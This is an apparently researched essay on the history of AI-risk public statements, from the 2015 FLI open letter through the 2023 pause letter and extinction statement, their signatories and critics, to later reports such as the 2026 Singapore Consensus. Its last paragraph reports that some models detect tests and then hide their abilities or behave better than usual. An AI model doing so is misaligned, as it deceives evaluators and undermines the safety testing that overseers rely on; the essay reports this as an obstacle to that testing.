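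The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the statement on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the text was short so that people who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies could all sign. He said the center had not wanted to propose a long list of remedies, which suggests that it helped write the statement.

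The organisers first showed the sentence to a few eminent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. It then reached the leading AI companies, where some employees signed it. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. This avoided the false names that had embarrassed FLI.

Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. The Center for AI Safety said in the statement's preface that it wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. In the technical sense, people have common knowledge of something when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose five worried researchers would each speak out only if at least two of the others did.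 All five may stay silent, even though they would be willing to speak together. Publishing a list only after all five have signed solves the problem, because nobody has to go first. Hendrycks wrote in his announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that he hoped to bring the risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without being dismissed.

### From pitfalls to extinction

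| | Open letter, January 2015 | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | FLI | FLI | Center for AI Safety |
| Request | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, then regulation | That the world treat the risk as a priority |
| Dangers named | "Potential pitfalls" | Propaganda, lost jobs, machines that replace people, loss of control of civilisation | Extinction |
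| Signatures | 11,251 in the end | 31,810 in the end | More than 350 at the launch |

The pause letter contains the boldest demand of the three statements but does not use the word "extinction". The extinction statement concerns the worst possible outcome but contains almost no specific demands, so a researcher who wanted more funding, an executive who wanted licences and a campaigner who wanted a ban could all sign it.

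### Who signed again

FLI's web page for the 2015 letter names 86 "prominent signatories". Below, a person counts as a 2023 signatory if their name also appears among the first 236 on the pause letter, or among those the Center for AI Safety displayed above its "Show More" button, either on 31 May 2023 or in a copy from 2024. Both lists continue beyond those names, so the count is a minimum.

At least 29 of the 86, or about a third, signed the extinction statement or the pause letter in 2023. Twenty-five signed the statement and twelve signed the letter, including eight who signed both. Musk, Steve Wozniak, Grady Booch and Ramon López de Mántaras signed only the letter.

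| Place on the 2015 list | Signed in 2023 | Not among the names counted |
|---|---|---|
| The first 15 names | Russell, Horvitz, Selman, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Hinton, Bengio, Norvig | Dietterich, Rossi, George, Phoenix, LeCun, Etzioni |
| CSER's founders, MIRI and Bostrom's institute | Tallinn, Rees, Price, Yudkowsky, Grace, Soares, Ord | Bostrom, Muehlhauser, Fallenstein, Sandberg, Dewey, Armstrong |
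| Others at universities and research institutes | Osborne, Steinhardt, Brynjolfsson, Christiano, Yampolskiy, Mackworth, López de Mántaras | Wooldridge, Kaelbling, Mitchell, Walsh, Shanahan, Parkes, Bach, Hibbard, Wissner-Gross, Weller, Hay, Boden, Hawking, Jacobstein, Müller, Eden, Kautz, Leyton-Brown, Vardi, Sincak, Davison, Weld, Roth, Arel, Church, Althoff |
| Everyone else, mostly at companies | Sutskever, Omohundro, Musk, Wozniak, Schaul, Booch | Banavar, Orseau, Aguera y Arcas, Goertzel, Mallah, Nosek, VanDevender, Grewe, Debic, Back, Witbrock, Reed, Stone, Hodjat, Vanhoucke, Blondeau, Dvorsky, Bishop, Huang |

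The people whose names are missing did not necessarily refuse to sign. Stephen Hawking had died in 2018, and the organisers may never have asked some of the others. But the absence of Yann LeCun and Tom Dietterich fits the doubts that both had expressed before. Nick Bostrom, whose book had done the most to make the subject famous, is also missing.

The overlap is largest among the signatories who mattered most for publicity. Nine of the first fifteen people on the 2015 list signed again, compared with 13 of the 58 in the last two rows. The mild 2015 letter had attracted both people who were worried and people who were not, and eight years later the two groups took different positions. Some people who had only watched the earlier debate also signed in 2023. Vincent Conitzer, who had described the chilly reception of Bostrom's talk at AAAI in 2016, signed both documents.

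### What the organisers owed to the earlier period

Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who had helped to found FLI in 2014, still led it as president and executive director. Bengio and Russell, whom it consulted on the pause letter, had both signed its 2015 letter. A new organisation would first have had to find staff, donors and willing professors, and could hardly have published the letter eight days after GPT-4's release.

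The Center for AI Safety was only about a year old, but it drew on older connections. Krueger was a former student of Bengio's and an affiliate of CSER, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023). Open Philanthropy, the main donor of the earlier period, helped fund the center, and its co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky signed the statement. Five of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also signed, including Dario Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic.

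The center was itself new, which suggests that an organiser did not need a long history to do this. Other groups also moved quickly. In the week of the pause letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. After Hinton's resignation, any competent group with his support could probably have recruited well-known signatories.

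However, neither the request to the commission nor UNESCO's appeal was about extinction. Without the older network, researchers would probably still have issued joint warnings about AI in 2023, but these might have focused on misinformation, privacy and jobs. The network's members had already decided which danger they wanted to warn about, and they knew which eminent researchers might agree.

### What a signature means

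Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the extinction statement and regretted it within days. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had noticed the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and he agreed that AI belonged in "the same bucket", as something to take seriously without panicking. He admitted he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. His name was still on the center's list in 2024.

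If a careful reader could misunderstand the 22-word sentence, others may have too, though few can have missed its subject after the headlines appeared. A more common difficulty is that the sentence gives no probability or date. It commits a signatory to the view that the risk is real and large enough to deserve the world's attention. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% this century could sign it as honestly as someone who expects extinction within ten years.

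Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, whom Schneier quoted with approval, thought most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They concluded that more urgent harms, such as inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies, deserved more weight. They may have been right about many of the signatories, but they were wrong about Hinton and Bengio, who had both sharply shortened their timelines.

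The statement asked for only a modest commitment, so a signature does not necessarily mean that someone changed their mind in 2023. Nearly half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey of summer 2022 had already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Researchers with that opinion could have signed the same sentence before ChatGPT existed, and needed only an invitation and respected co-signatories to sign it in May 2023. The signatures therefore reflect both new alarm and older concern that had become public, and their number does not show how much there was of each.

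### The charge of self-interest

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement while their companies competed to build more powerful systems. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported the suspicion that the statement was hype. Critics pointed to harm AI was already doing through biased algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and heavy use of resources.

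A chief executive could gain from such a warning in several ways. It could impress investors by suggesting that the company's product is powerful enough to end the world. Altman also supported government licences for the most advanced models, and a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small rival can. Talk of extinction may also distract politicians from rules that would restrict companies sooner. In the same month, Altman threatened to take OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned AI law, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

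Self-interest cannot explain the list as a whole, because most of the AI scientists on it worked at universities and Hinton had just given up his job at Google. The executives' concern also predated their companies' chatbots. Hassabis had signed the 2015 letter, and Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems* in 2016. Executives can be sincerely worried and also profit from saying so, and their motives do not settle whether their claims are true.

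Still, the executives' signatures reveal little about how worried they were, because signing required almost no sacrifice. A pause would have required a large one, and Roose noted that few people at the leading laboratories had signed the letter demanding a pause. FLI believed that the companies would like to pause, but that each feared losing ground to its competitors if it stopped alone. Such a company would keep training its models even if its leaders were frightened, so continued training does not prove that they were insincere.

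Even the pause letter's stricter demand could have benefited some AI companies. When the letter came out, Musk had just founded an AI company, xAI, but had not yet announced it, according to AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. A six-month halt on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have given a new company time to catch up.

### From statements to official reports

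After May 2023 many of the same people began to write for governments. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024. In October 2023 Krueger, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and others posted *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, and *Science* published a version in 2024. At least a dozen of its authors also signed the extinction statement.

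The paper covers much that the single sentence left out. It describes large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems, and proposes priorities for research and regulation. To show how little time there might be, it notes that GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten in 2019, but four years later AI systems could write software and give advice on intellectual topics.

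The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, does not recommend particular policies to governments. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, called for a ban on developing superintelligence in its Statement on Superintelligence of autumn 2025. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Russell signed the statement, and by 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures. According to AISafety.info, AI companies have not endorsed such bans.

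Companies were much more willing to take part when the subject was research. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities grew out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) stress that it is not a policy document, and they argue that rivals can share safety research without giving up much competitive advantage. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark sat on its 14-member steering committee, and at least half of the committee's members had signed the extinction statement. Jaan Tallinn and Hendrycks were among the contributors.

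Parts of Bengio and colleagues' research agenda closely resemble the one that Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote for the 2015 letter. The 2015 agenda had the headings verification, validity, security and control, and the later one has sections on verification, validation and control. Engineers used these terms long before anyone applied them to AI risk, but the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, because two of the three people who wrote the 2015 agenda helped to lead the work in 2026.

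The later agenda has a new section on society's resilience, because growing misuse had shown that developers could not prevent every harm. It also treats several problems that were hypothetical in 2015 as current. AI companies now use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and people may struggle to check the supervisors. Some models can detect tests, and may then hide their abilities or behave better than they otherwise would. Bostrom warned in 2014 that a machine might pass its tests this way. Bengio and colleagues describe such behaviour as a major practical obstacle to safety testing.
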